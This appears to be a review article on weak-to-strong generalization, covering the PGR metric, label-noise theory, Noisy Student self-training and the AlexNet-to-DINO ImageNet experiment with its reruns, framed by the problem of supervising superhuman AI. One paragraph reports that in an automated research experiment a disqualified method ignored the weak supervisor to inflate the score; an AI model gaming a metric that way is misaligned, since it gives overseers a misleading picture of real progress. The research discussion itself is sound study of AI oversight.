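# Weak-to-strong generalization in vision, speech and multimodal models

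## How a student can outperform the model that labels its data

In weak-to-strong generalization, a strong model trained on labels from a weaker model often becomes more accurate than that weaker model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI named the phenomenon in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which they wrote out of an interest in supervision. Developers steer AI systems largely by having people judge the output, which works only while people can tell good output from bad. Nobody can do that reliably for a million lines of intricate code. To study this problem ahead of time, the researchers had a small language model supervise a large one in place of a person.

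Much of the later work has also used language models, but images and speech offer a different test. A language model has been trained on a great deal of human text, probably including discussions of the benchmark questions, so the right answers may be unusually easy to draw out of it. Burns and colleagues call this pretraining leakage and list it among the main weaknesses of their setup. A vision model can learn from photographs alone, without any class names, so they added a small experiment in which an old image classifier, AlexNet, labeled photographs for newer models.

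### The experiment and its score

Researchers first train a small pretrained model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels for a task. The supervisor then labels new examples, and researchers train a larger pretrained model, the strong student, on those labels. Finally, they train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score, called the strong ceiling, serves as an estimate of the best the student could do on the task. For their language tasks, Burns and colleagues split each dataset in half, so that the supervisor learned from one half and labeled the other. Training the student on the weak labels with the standard loss and no correction is called naive training.

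A pseudo-label is a label that a model produces for use as training data. It can be hard, meaning a single class ("cat"), or soft, meaning a probability for each class (70% cat, 20% fox, 10% dog), which also shows how confident the model was. Self-supervised pretraining means learning from images or audio without human labels, for instance by training a network to produce matching outputs for two crops of one photograph. A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on the features of a pretrained network without changing the network.

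The usual score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student score − supervisor score) / (ceiling score − supervisor score)

Suppose the supervisor is right on 60% of test examples, the ceiling is 80%, and the student reaches 70%. The student has covered 10 of the 20 points, so its PGR is 0.5. A student that stayed at 60% would have a PGR of 0, and one that fell to 58% would have a PGR of −0.1. Because PGR is a ratio, it doesn't show the size of the gap. If the ceiling were 62%, a one-point gain would also give a PGR of 0.5.

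### Random and systematic errors

Whether a student learns to repeat the errors in its training labels depends heavily on how those errors are distributed.

Suppose a task has ten classes and the supervisor's labels are 60% correct, with its errors spread evenly. Then 60% of cat photographs are labeled "cat", and each of the nine wrong classes gets about 4%. The student cannot tell which cat photographs are mislabeled, so its best guess for every one is "cat", even when predicting the weak labels themselves. A student that can tell the ten classes apart therefore scores 100% after training on labels that are 60% correct.

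A supervisor with the same 60% accuracy could instead make systematic errors. Suppose it labels six classes perfectly and mislabels each of the other four the same way every time, so that every truck becomes a "car". Because no truck is ever labeled as anything else, the student learns these mistakes along with the correct labels and also scores 60%.

Some labeling errors are random, meaning that nothing in the input predicts them, while others are systematic and follow a pattern that the student can learn. In *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) calculated how many errors a learner can tolerate. With *k* classes and an error rate *ε* spread evenly over the wrong classes, the true class receives a fraction 1 − *ε* of the labels and each wrong class receives *ε*/(*k* − 1). These fractions are equal at *ε* = (*k*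 − 1)/*k*, so with ten classes a perfect learner can still identify the true class as long as fewer than 90% of the labels are wrong. If all the errors in a class go to one wrong class, the limit falls to 50%. Small neural networks trained on simulated data broke down near these limits. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) had earlier reported that networks tolerate even unevenly distributed errors as long as the correct label remains slightly more common than any wrong one.

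Both thresholds assume that an error doesn't depend on what the particular image looks like. When Oyen and colleagues instead concentrated the errors on the clearest examples of each class, accuracy fell significantly with only 10% or 20% of the labels wrong.

A real supervisor's errors depend on the image, which is a problem for the averaging explanation. A trained classifier shown the same photograph twice makes the same mistake twice. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) address this objection in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They assume that wrongly labeled examples tend to resemble correctly labeled ones, and that the student gives similar answers to similar inputs. To copy a wrong label, the student would then also have to answer wrongly on the correctly labeled neighbors, which increases the training loss. The student that best fits the weak labels therefore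 does not reproduce some of the supervisor's mistakes.

They call this connectedness expansion and measure its strength by *c*. Without expansion, the best general bound on the student's true error is its disagreement with the weak labels plus *α*, the error rate of those labels. Expansion replaces *α* with *α*(1 − 3*c*/2), which is negative when *c* is above 2/3. The bound also includes a penalty for inputs where the student's answer changes between neighbors.

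One test of this theory used movie reviews, with a word-counting rule as the supervisor. The rule labeled a review positive if it used "incredible" more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse was true, and otherwise gave no label. A student that only weighs individual words can reproduce this rule exactly by putting all its weight on those two words, and then it learns nothing more. A linear probe on the features of a pretrained sentence encoder cannot copy the rule as exactly. On the negative reviews that the rule labeled, the rule was wrong 11% of the time and the probe was wrong 4% of the time in the worst of five runs. On the positive reviews, the figures were 33% and 35%. Measured expansion was 0.85 for the negative reviews and 0.50 for the positive ones. As the theory predicted, the probe failed to improve on the rule where expansion was lower, though the test covered only one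 dataset and one crude rule.

Which errors count as systematic therefore depends on the student. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) argues that a student inherits the parts of the supervisor's error that it can represent and may filter out the rest, so the most accurate supervisor is not necessarily the best one for a given student. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) argues that more pseudo-labels do not remove the inherited error, because they repeat the same bias. They can even hurt. Burns and colleagues point out that naive training on unlimited weak labels should lead to perfect imitation of the supervisor and a PGR of zero. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) derives one regime in which the student beats its supervisor only while the number of pseudo-labels stays within a bounded range, and another in which more pseudo-labels help if the student is wide enough.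 In the linear models of *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), the student removes the supervisor's noise, but what the supervisor misses altogether still limits the student's score.

### Tests with manufactured errors

Burns and colleagues tested the role of error structure by building supervisors whose mistakes they controlled. They trained linear probes on the features that a mid-sized language model computes for SciQ, a set of science questions. The supervisors used only the first few features, while the students used all of them, so a student could in principle reproduce any supervisor exactly. The students improved little on their supervisors, and their predictions matched the weak labels far more often than those labels were correct.

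The researchers then replaced those labels with correct ones and flipped some at random until the accuracy matched. Students trained on the randomly flipped labels were much more accurate than the labels themselves. The researchers also took labels from a supervisor with 300 features and added random flips on top of the supervisor's own mistakes. The student trained on these labels roughly matched the supervisor's accuracy before the flips, because it removed the random errors but kept the supervisor's systematic ones.

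Further experiments compared sets of labels that had the same error rate but placed the errors on different examples: random ones, the longest prompts, the shortest prompts, those on which the ceiling model was least sure, or those on which it was most confidently right. PGR varied widely between the sets. When the errors fell on the longest prompts, a pattern that is very easy to learn, students began copying them much sooner than they copied a real weak model's errors.

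In the extreme case, the researchers wrote the weak label into the prompt as the opinion of whoever was asking, so the student could imitate the label just by reading it. Average PGR dropped to 0.002, from around 0.2 on the same tasks without the hint. This matters for the original concern about human supervisors, because a model that has read enough human writing may be able to predict human errors about as easily as it can read a label in its prompt. Ordinary small models seem harder to imitate. In the main experiments, larger students agreed with their supervisor's mistakes less than smaller students did.

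### The pattern in text

Those main experiments covered three kinds of task and used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. On 22 standard language datasets, naive training recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and often more than half with the largest students. On chess puzzles, PGR was above 40% for some closely matched supervisor-student pairs and near zero for the weakest supervisors, and it fell as the student grew. Some chess students did worse than the same model with no training on puzzles.

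The results were worst for reward modeling, the task of predicting which of two chatbot replies a person preferred. Naive training usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Of the three tasks, this one is the closest to how developers align their models, so its result deserves more weight than the other two.

Gains were almost universal, but a large gap usually remained, partly because students began to fit the supervisor's errors during training. When the student was much stronger than the supervisor, its true accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best point would have added about 5 percentage points of PGR in reward modeling and 15 on the language datasets, but finding that point requires correct labels, which nobody has in this setting.

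The basic effect also appears in open models. The research group EleutherAI had Qwen1.5 0.5B label data for Llama 3 8B, and PGR was positive on all 21 datasets that left room for a gain. The group then tried to improve on naive training by having the student relabel its own data, changing the loss, and filtering out suspicious labels, but none of these helped consistently. The group suggests that naive training may already draw out most of what a student of this size knows about such tasks.

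Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which Qwen1.5-0.5B taught Qwen3-4B. Two researchers spent a week tuning known methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine copies of the AI model Claude then searched for better methods and reached 0.97. The best method carried over to mathematics (0.94) and less well to code (0.47), and it gave no statistically significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model. One disqualified method shows that a high PGR does not prove the student learned from the weak labels. It ignored the supervisor and told the student to pick the most common answer to each problem, which was usually right.

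The same doubt arises without any cheating. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained OLMo2-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on answers from a one-billion-parameter model in the same family. Averaged over five question-answering benchmarks, the supervisor scored 43.1%, the student 74.7% and the ceiling 81.2%, which gives a PGR of 0.83. But the student had scored 73.8% before training on any weak labels, which would already give a PGR of 0.81. Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure from the student's own starting score, and by that measure naive training recovered 12% of the improvement that correct labels would have produced. Training only on the answers that a separate filter rated most reliable raised the student's score to 80.9%, so the weak labels did contain useful information.

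### Four questions for every case

A reported gain, in text or anywhere else, is hard to interpret without the answers to four questions.

1. Who is the weak supervisor, and in what sense is it weak? A smaller network, an older one and a person without expertise make different mistakes, and a student can correct only some kinds.
2. What did the student know beforehand? The OLMo2 figures show how much of an apparent gain can predate the training, and a student whose pretraining already included the task is a different case from one that has only seen unlabeled images.
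3. Did the supervisor label data that it had not trained on? A model can memorize the correct labels of its own training examples. If it then labels those same examples, the student is partly learning from the original correct labels at second hand.
4. What independent truth did the researchers score the student against? EleutherAI kept four separate portions of data, used correct labels to train the supervisor and for the final test, and let the student see only weak labels in between, even for deciding when to stop. A test set that shares the supervisor's errors would reward a student for copying them.

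## Noisy labels and self-training in computer vision before 2023

Years before the 2023 language-model experiments, computer vision researchers were training models that were more accurate than their training labels. Careful labeling is expensive. ImageNet, the standard benchmark for classifying photographs, has 1.28 million training images that people sorted into 1,000 classes. Many researchers therefore studied how to train on cheaper labels, and this work grew into several overlapping fields.

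In weakly supervised learning, researchers train models on unreliable labels, such as hashtags or the output of simple rules. Noisy-label learning deals with datasets in which some labels are wrong and nobody knows which. In semi-supervised learning, a model learns from both labeled and unlabeled data. Self-training is a form of semi-supervised learning in which a model trained on the labeled data produces pseudo-labels for the unlabeled data, and a new model trains on both.

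Knowledge distillation also trains a student on a teacher's outputs, but the teacher is usually the stronger model. *Knowledge Distillation ≈ Label Smoothing* (Sultan, 2023) describes the method's original purpose as helping a small student learn a task from a higher-capacity teacher.

| Approach | Source of the labels | Does the student get correct labels? | Is the student stronger than the source? | Goal |
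|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly supervised learning | Hashtags, rules and other cheap sources | Sometimes, often in a final stage | The source is often not a model | Save on careful labeling |
| Noisy-label learning | People or websites that make mistakes | Yes, mixed in with wrong ones | The source is often not a model | Learn well despite the errors |
| Semi-supervised learning | People for some examples, often a model for the rest | Yes | Sometimes | Make use of unlabeled data |
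| Knowledge distillation | A teacher model | Usually | Usually not | Get a smaller, faster model |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker model standing in for a person | No | Yes | Draw out what the student already knows |

### Many random labels for each correct one

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues measured how many wrong labels an image classifier can tolerate. They kept a fixed set of correctly labeled images and added increasing numbers of randomly labeled ones. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a small convolutional network still scored 91% with 100 random labels for every correct one. With ten digits, a random label is right a tenth of the time, so about 11 of every 101 labels were correct, compared with 10.1 if all had been random.

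Networks tolerated less label noise on harder datasets. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs, the best network still reached 85% accuracy with 10 random labels for every correct one. On ImageNet, with 5 random labels for every correct one, the true class was among the network's top five predictions 70% of the time. Larger networks were generally more robust to the noise.

In a further test on MNIST, with 20 noisy labels per correct one, networks also tolerated unevenly distributed errors. It made little difference whether the wrong labels favored digits that networks easily confuse or ones they rarely confuse.

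The network needed more correct labels as the noise increased. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, it needed about 2,000 correct labels when each came with 10 random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with 50. For the same amount of data, correct labels always worked better. Unlike a weaker model's errors, these errors never depended on the particular image, so the experiments can't show how well a student would learn from a real supervisor.

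Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) later confirmed the result for errors spread evenly over the wrong classes. In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, they proved that with enough data, certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as long as the error rate stays below the limit Oyen and colleagues calculated for such errors.

### Pretraining on hashtags

In *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining* (2018), Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues at Facebook used naturally noisy labels on a far larger scale, training networks to predict the hashtags on up to 3.5 billion public Instagram images. They merged synonyms such as #brownbear and #ursusarctos but did little other cleaning. *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models* (2022) later listed several reasons why hashtags are poor labels. Some hashtags, such as #repost, don't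 describe the picture, and people leave out much of what a photograph shows.

The team then gave each network a new final layer and trained it further on ImageNet's correct labels. The best one reached 85.4% accuracy, compared with 79.8% for training on ImageNet alone. To see how much label noise mattered, the researchers randomly replaced some of the hashtags before pretraining and then trained only a linear probe on ImageNet, since retraining the whole network might have hidden the damage. Replacing 10% of the hashtags lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, and replacing 25% lowered it by about two.

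These replacements were random and came on top of whatever errors the hashtags already contained, so the test is weak evidence about systematic errors. The choice of hashtags mattered more. Networks pretrained on 1,500 hashtags matched to ImageNet's classes did best on the usual 1,000-class test, but on a 9,000-class version they trailed networks pretrained on 17,000 hashtags by about 7 points. Hashtags also don't indicate where things are in a picture, and pretraining on them hurt keypoint detection, in which a model marks points such as a person's joints. The score was 65.3%, against 67.0% after ImageNet pretraining.

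The network in the hashtag experiment was pretrained on weak labels and then learned the ImageNet classes from more than a million correct labels. Weak-to-strong training instead uses the weak labels last, on a student that is already pretrained. The experiment also doesn't show whether the network outperformed its weak supervisor, because nobody measured how accurate the hashtags would have been as ImageNet labels.

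### Noisy Student

A year later, a team at Google beat the hashtag models using images with no human labels beyond ImageNet's own. Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, used EfficientNets, a family of image classifiers that runs from the small B0 to the large B7, plus a still larger model called L2. Their method is a loop:

1. Train a teacher on ImageNet's correct labels. The first teacher, a B7 with 66 million parameters, came from a model type that scored 85.0%.
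2. Let the teacher assign soft labels to images from outside ImageNet. The team started from 300 million, dropped those on which a small classifier had low confidence, and balanced the classes. That left 81 million different images, some of them duplicated to make 130 million.
3. Train a student at least as large as the teacher on the correct labels and the pseudo-labels together. During training, distort the student's input images and randomly switch off parts of its network. The teacher gets clean images and runs with all its parts on.
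4. Use the student as the next teacher, label the images again, and train a new student.

The first L2 student reached 87.6%, the second 88.1% and the third 88.4%. L2 had 480 million parameters and scored 85.5% when trained on ImageNet's labels alone, so the larger network accounts for 0.5 points of the gain and repeated self-training for the other 2.9. L2 improved much more on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that are unusually hard for classifiers, rising from 49.6% to 83.7%.

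PGR is not meaningful for this experiment. With 85.0% as the supervisor's score and 85.5% as the ceiling, the first student would have a PGR of 5.2. The 85.5% comes from a model trained only on ImageNet, while the student was trained on ImageNet and 81 million other images. A real ceiling would require correct labels for those images too.

Xie and colleagues argue that noise lets a student outperform the teacher whose soft labels it learns from. Without noise, a student that matched the teacher exactly would already fit those labels as well as possible and have nothing more to learn from them. In their method, the teacher labels a clean photograph and the student must predict the same label from a distorted version, which pushes it to ignore the distortion.

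They checked this by using a B5 as both teacher and student and removing the noise on the unlabeled images step by step. The B5 scored 84.0% when trained on correct labels alone and 85.1% with the full method. It scored 84.6% without image distortion and 84.3% without any noise. With only 1.3 million unlabeled images, the student trained without noise scored 83.2%, just below its 83.3% baseline. Noise therefore explains most of the gain, though a small gain remained without it when there was plenty of unlabeled data.

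Student size mattered too, but less than it first appears. A B0 teacher with 77.3% accuracy produced a B0 student with 77.9% and a larger B1 student with 79.5%. Xie and colleagues conclude that a large student is important. But a B1 trained on correct labels without a teacher scores 79.2%, so the B0 teacher improved the B1 student by only 0.3 points, while a B1 teacher improved it by 0.7. Better teachers produced better students throughout.

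In the appendix experiment most like naive training, students trained only on pseudo-labels did much worse than networks of the same size trained on correct labels (72.6% against 77.3% for B0, and 76.5% against 81.7% for B3). Xie and colleagues attribute this to distribution shift, since many of the outside images belonged to no ImageNet class. Further training on the correct labels brought the two students back to 77.5% and 81.7%, and training on both kinds of label at once gave 77.9% and 82.1%. The loop's success therefore depended on training the student on the correct labels that its teacher had learned from.

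Researchers have also used self-training for object detection and speech recognition.

### Old method or new question?

One view is that weak-to-strong generalization is a new name for this older work. Burns and colleagues themselves call weak-to-strong learning a special type of weakly supervised learning, and their most successful method for language tasks is close to self-training. They call it the confidence loss. Instead of the plain weak label, the student trains toward a mixture:

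target = (1 − *α*) × weak label + *α* × student's own hard prediction

Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 60% chance of being correct, the student predicts that it is wrong, and *α*, the weight on the student's prediction, is 0.75. The target is then 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.15, so the student can keep predicting that the answer is wrong. The student's predictions are less reliable early in training, so *α* starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of the run. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Burns and colleagues note that it resembles self-training and older methods for noisy labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also borrows from this older work, using a technique from semi-supervised learning to smooth weak labels across similar questions.

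*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization* (2019) is a precedent for using weak teachers. In its experiments, weaker image classifiers taught stronger ones, and poorly trained classifiers taught better ones. These teachers helped their students, contrary to common belief. The paper's title suggests that soft labels may help by discouraging overconfidence, regardless of what the teacher knows. Sultan disputes that distillation works this way in general. If the explanation is right, a bad teacher could help a student that is also learning from correct labels, but it would be no use as the student's only source of labels.

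The opposing view is that weak-to-strong experiments isolate the effect of what the student already knows, which the older experiments did not. Burns and colleagues note that the student in Noisy Student started from random weights and had correct labels. Their own students had extensive pretraining and saw only weak labels, and the intended gap in ability between teacher and student was huge, like that between a third grader and a twelfth grader. They hope the student already knows how to do the task, so the labels only have to show it which task is wanted, and they call this eliciting the student's knowledge. *DC-W2S* (2026) similarly contrasts weak-to-strong training, which relies on the student's internal representations, with older weak supervision, which tried to combine conflicting labels into better ones.

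Most of the older remedies for noisy labels did not carry over to weak-to-strong generalization in text. Burns and colleagues tried stronger dropout, a loss designed for noisy labels, and a penalty for changing the answer when a question is rephrased, which is roughly the text version of distorting a photograph. None improved on naive training. Keeping only the supervisor's most confident labels helped when the labels were about 60% accurate but stopped helping at around 70% to 80%. Burns and colleagues did not tune these methods carefully, so their results are fairly weak evidence that learning from noisy labels and weak-to-strong generalization are deeply different problems.

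*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) makes the same point theoretically. In its framework, training on weak labels does not converge on the right answer even with unlimited data, and a standard transfer-learning remedy helps little when the labels for the target task are also weak. But systematic errors would cause the first failure in any noisy dataset, so only the second supports treating weak-to-strong training as a separate problem.

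In both self-training and a typical weak-to-strong experiment, the teacher has learned from correct labels. The difference is that the weak-to-strong student trains without them. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Superalignment*, show how much this matters. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, they used a MobileNet-V2 with 66.9% accuracy to teach a ResNet50 that reaches 80.4% when trained on correct labels. With ordinary distillation, the student scored 78.6% when it also had the correct labels and 73.3% when it had only the teacher's. We therefore can't infer from results like Noisy Student's how well a student would do on weak labels alone.

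The claim about eliciting knowledge is harder to defend using PGR. That 73.3% corresponds to a PGR of 0.48, and the ResNet50 baseline in this comparison was trained from scratch, so it had no large store of earlier knowledge to elicit. Some of the gain may come from correct labels the teacher memorized, since in ordinary distillation the teacher labels the images it was trained on. But *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) also analyzes weak-to-strong gains mathematically for a student that starts from random weights. A student can therefore beat its supervisor just by failing to reproduce some of the supervisor's errors, as the older vision work suggests. Showing that weak labels elicit existing knowledge requires comparing students with and without the relevant pretraining, all trained on the same weak labels.

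## AlexNet labeling ImageNet for self-supervised students

Burns and colleagues designed their image experiment to avoid pretraining leakage, so they chose students whose pretraining contained no class labels at all.

The supervisor was AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012 trained to classify photographs using ImageNet's training labels. It correctly classifies 56.6% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. AlexNet labeled 40,000 of these images to train the students, which were then tested against the correct labels of the other 10,000. AlexNet had not trained on any of the validation images, so it could not pass on correct labels it had memorized. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the students got about 40 images per class, of which AlexNet labeled about 23 correctly on average.

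### What DINO learns without labels

Both students came from DINO, a self-supervised method that researchers at Facebook published in 2021. DINO uses two copies of a network and cuts several crops from each photograph, some covering most of the picture and some only a small part. The first copy receives all the crops and the second only the large ones. Training pushes the first copy to produce the same output for a small crop, say a dog's ear, as the second produces for most of the dog. The second copy isn't trained directly, and its weights are a running average of the first copy's. The two copies' outputs would also match if both gave one fixed output for every photograph, so DINO adjusts the second copy's outputs to keep them varied across photographs and decisive on each one.

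To match these outputs, the network has to learn what the parts of a photograph have in common, which is often the object in it. This training doesn't teach it the name people use for the object, such as "dog".

Burns and colleagues trained linear probes on two DINO networks, the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the larger ViT-B/8, a vision transformer that processes an image as a grid of 8×8-pixel patches.

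### A larger gain but a smaller share of the gap

| Student | AlexNet | Student's score | Strong ceiling | Points gained | Size of gap | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 4.1 | 7.1 | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 7.6 | 18.3 | 41.5% |

For ResNet-50, 4.1/7.1 gives 57.7%, and the published 57.8% presumably comes from unrounded scores.

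ViT-B/8 gained nearly twice as many points as ResNet-50, but its gap was more than two and a half times as large. Its better features put it 11.2 points above ResNet-50 in accuracy with correct labels, but only 3.5 points above with AlexNet's labels. The ViT-B/8 student would have needed about 67.2% accuracy to match ResNet-50's PGR.

One plausible reason is that the photographs only ViT-B/8 can classify are difficult, and AlexNet labels them less accurately than average. Burns and colleagues did not break the results down by difficulty, so this is a guess. In their chess experiments, PGR also fell as students grew larger.

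ResNet-50's PGR is also less stable than ViT-B/8's. Because its gap is so small, one extra point of student accuracy would raise its PGR by 14 percentage points, compared with 5.5 for ViT-B/8. Accuracy measured on 10,000 images has a standard error of about half a point.

### How much human supervision remained

Burns and colleagues conclude that the experiment has no pretraining leakage, since DINO was pretrained without labels for ImageNet or any other classification task. They describe the student's knowledge of the task as latent. This matters to their larger question because a future model's superhuman knowledge may also be latent, with no human examples of it in the training data.

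DINO was pretrained without labels, but human judgment still shaped the images it saw. It learned from ImageNet's training set, as AlexNet had. To build that set, people chose 1,000 classes, collected pictures for each, and discarded those that didn't fit. DINO therefore saw well over a thousand photographs of a typical class and few of anything outside the 1,000 classes.

The resulting features already group photographs largely by class, so the weak labels are mostly needed to name the groups. *DINOv2* (2023), which describes a successor to DINO, reports test results for ViT-S/8, a smaller relative of the second student. Giving each photograph the label of its nearest labeled neighbors in feature space was correct 78.6% of the time. A linear probe was only slightly better, at 79.2%.

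Both figures exceed the 74.9% ceiling of the larger ViT-B/8, most likely because they rely on ImageNet's full training set of 1.28 million labeled images, while the ceiling probe had only 40,000. The ceiling therefore shows only how well a probe can do with about 40 labels per class.

The labels could also have influenced the student less directly. *DINOv2* points out that researchers developed most self-supervised methods while checking accuracy on ImageNet's validation set. DINO's training loss used no labels, but a method that separated ImageNet's classes badly would probably not have become popular enough to be used in this experiment.

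The experiment removes the most obvious form of leakage but leaves a milder one. It is still a cleaner test than the text experiments. However, people could not curate a similar pretraining set for categories they cannot recognize, which are the ones that matter for supervising superhuman models.

### The linear probe and the training time

A linear probe can learn one of AlexNet's consistent errors, such as confusing two kinds of bird, only if some weighted sum of DINO's features reproduces that error. Retraining the whole student would have made it able to fit more of AlexNet's errors, so using a probe may have kept these students from learning some of them.

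The text experiments are partly reassuring. When Burns and colleagues repeated some of them with linear probes on frozen language models, the results were qualitatively similar to those from retraining the whole model. But probes can still imitate a supervisor. In their SciQ experiments, probes readily copied the errors of a supervisor that used a subset of the student's own features. AlexNet's features are quite different from DINO's, which is probably more important than the probe being linear.

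Burns and colleagues did not report how often their ImageNet students repeated AlexNet's wrong answers. The closest available evidence is in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025), where Mulgund and Pabbaraju reran the experiment with the same supervisor and students. They measured misfit, which is how far the student's predicted probabilities remain from the weak labels after training. On both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, ViT-B/8 had a larger misfit than ResNet-50 and was also more accurate, so its larger departures from AlexNet's labels were improvements on balance.

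Their theory explains why a poor fit can be a good sign:

student's true loss ≤ supervisor's true loss − misfit + error term

Loss here is cross-entropy, which penalizes a model for giving the correct class a low probability. The result requires that the student's features can express the correct answers exactly, and that the student is an unusual one, a weighted average of *k* linear classifiers trained to minimize the misfit, or its distance from the supervisor. Training brings the student as close to the supervisor as its features allow, and the remaining misfit counts as improvement. If the student can copy the supervisor perfectly, the misfit is zero and the theory does not guarantee any improvement.

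For *c* classes and *k* classifiers, the error term grows in proportion to √(*c*/*k*). Mulgund and Pabbaraju used 100 classifiers, so the theory guarantees little for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. In their experiments on real data, the misfit was also consistently larger than the gain. They attribute much of this to the features, which could not express the correct answers exactly even after training on correct labels. The ordering of the two students supports the theory, but a comparison of only two students is limited evidence.

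On the original numbers alone, some of the difference between 57.8% and 41.5% could also come from training time. Burns and colleagues trained the ResNet-50 probe for 20 passes through the data and the ViT-B/8 probe for 5, without giving a reason. In batches of 128, that is about 6,250 updates for ResNet-50 and 1,560 for ViT-B/8. Shorter training could have helped ViT-B/8 by leaving less time to fit AlexNet's errors, or hurt it by stopping before the probe had learned the classes.

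### Higher scores in every rerun

Burns and colleagues also published code for the experiment, warning that its settings are not exactly the paper's. The code keeps the same 20 and 5 passes, but both students did better than in the paper, and ViT-B/8's PGR rose from 41.5% to 57%.

The most thorough rerun is by Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, who needed a baseline for experiments on unfamiliar images. Using the original AlexNet and a ResNet-50 student, they found a PGR of 74%, averaged over five random splits of the validation set. That implies a student score of about 62.0%. For ViT-B/8 they wanted several different supervisors, so they replaced AlexNet's final layers with freshly initialized ones and retrained it on ImageNet. The retrained versions averaged 54.9%. Over ten runs the naive student averaged 66.8% under a ceiling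 of 74.5%:

PGR = (66.83 − 54.90) / (74.49 − 54.90) = 11.93 / 19.59 ≈ 61%

| Student | Experiment | AlexNet | Student's score | Strong ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Burns and colleagues, paper | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
| ResNet-50 | Burns and colleagues, public code | 56.6% | 61.9% | 64.5% | 67% |
| ResNet-50 | Jeon and colleagues, original AlexNet | 56.3% | about 62.0% | 64.0% | 74% |
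| ViT-B/8 | Burns and colleagues, paper | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |
| ViT-B/8 | Burns and colleagues, public code | 56.6% | 66.6% | 74.0% | 57% |
| ViT-B/8 | Jeon and colleagues, retrained AlexNet | 54.9% | 66.8% | 74.5% | 61% |

The basic finding is well supported, since every student beat AlexNet by at least 4 points. In each set of experiments, ViT-B/8 gained more accuracy but recovered a smaller share of its performance gap (PGR). Jeon and colleagues considered only training lengths of 30 to 100 passes for their main image experiments, so a short run is unlikely to fully explain ViT-B/8's lower PGR.

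The two ResNet-50 reruns have nearly identical student scores, but their PGRs differ by 7 percentage points because of small differences, half a point or less, in the supervisor and ceiling scores. The PGR of 74% had a standard deviation of almost 6 percentage points across the five splits.

### Why the original ViT-B/8 result was lower

The difference between 42% and 61% comes mostly from the student's score, which was 64.2% in the paper and between 66.6% and 66.8% in the reruns. The ceilings barely differ, and the weaker supervisor in the 2025 rerun accounts for little of the difference. If AlexNet had scored 56.6% in that rerun and the other two numbers had stayed the same, the PGR would still have been 57%, about the same as with the public code.

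Longer training cannot be the main reason, because the public code reached 66.6% with the original 5 passes. The choice of test images doesn't look like a sufficient explanation either, because the public code sets aside a random 10,000 of the 50,000 images, and two random test sets of that size would rarely differ by 2.4 points.

Label type is a better candidate explanation. The public code trains students on AlexNet's soft labels, and Jeon and colleagues also used soft labels. Burns and colleagues specify soft labels for the language datasets and hard labels for chess, but don't specify either for ImageNet. If their ImageNet students learned from hard labels, they had less information to learn from. This would also fit the ViT-B/8 results. The student trained on AlexNet's labels did better with the public code than in the paper, while the ceiling, which doesn't depend on label type, was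 0.9 points lower.

Liu and Alahi (2024), in *Co-Supervised Learning*, used both hard and soft labels in a similar experiment, with AlexNet's features for the supervisor and a DINOv2 student. They wanted to separate weak-to-strong generalization from the benefit that soft labels can have even when a poor teacher produces them.

The learning rate is the other main possible explanation. The paper gives only a single value, 0.001, but the public code lowers the rate gradually to zero, and Jeon and colleagues adopted the same schedule. A falling rate could reduce the effect of the last few mislabeled batches on the probe. The evidence doesn't show which of the two changes was responsible, and because Jeon and colleagues built on the public code, their agreement with it is not independent confirmation. Running that code once with hard labels and once with a constant learning rate would probably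 settle this.

This uncertainty affects how to read claims about better training methods. Mulgund and Pabbaraju also exceed 64.2% with ViT-B/8, and they identify their unusual probe training as the only difference from the original setup. But the public code also exceeds 64.2% with an ordinary probe and the standard loss.

Jeon and colleagues compared methods under more uniform conditions. Naive training gave 66.8%, and the confidence loss raised this to 68.3%. The best result, 68.6%, came from a version of Liu and Alahi's method with seven AlexNets as supervisors. Training ViT-B/8 in two stages, with ResNet-50 as an intermediate student, lowered the score to 65.7%, and one way of combining three supervisors gave 50.0%, worse than AlexNet itself. The largest improvement over naive training was 1.8 points, less than the 2.4-point gap between the original paper's result and that of its public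 code. A new method for this task therefore needs a naive baseline from the same code, since beating the published 64.2% is very weak evidence of improvement.

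## An adaptive loss for weak supervision of larger image models

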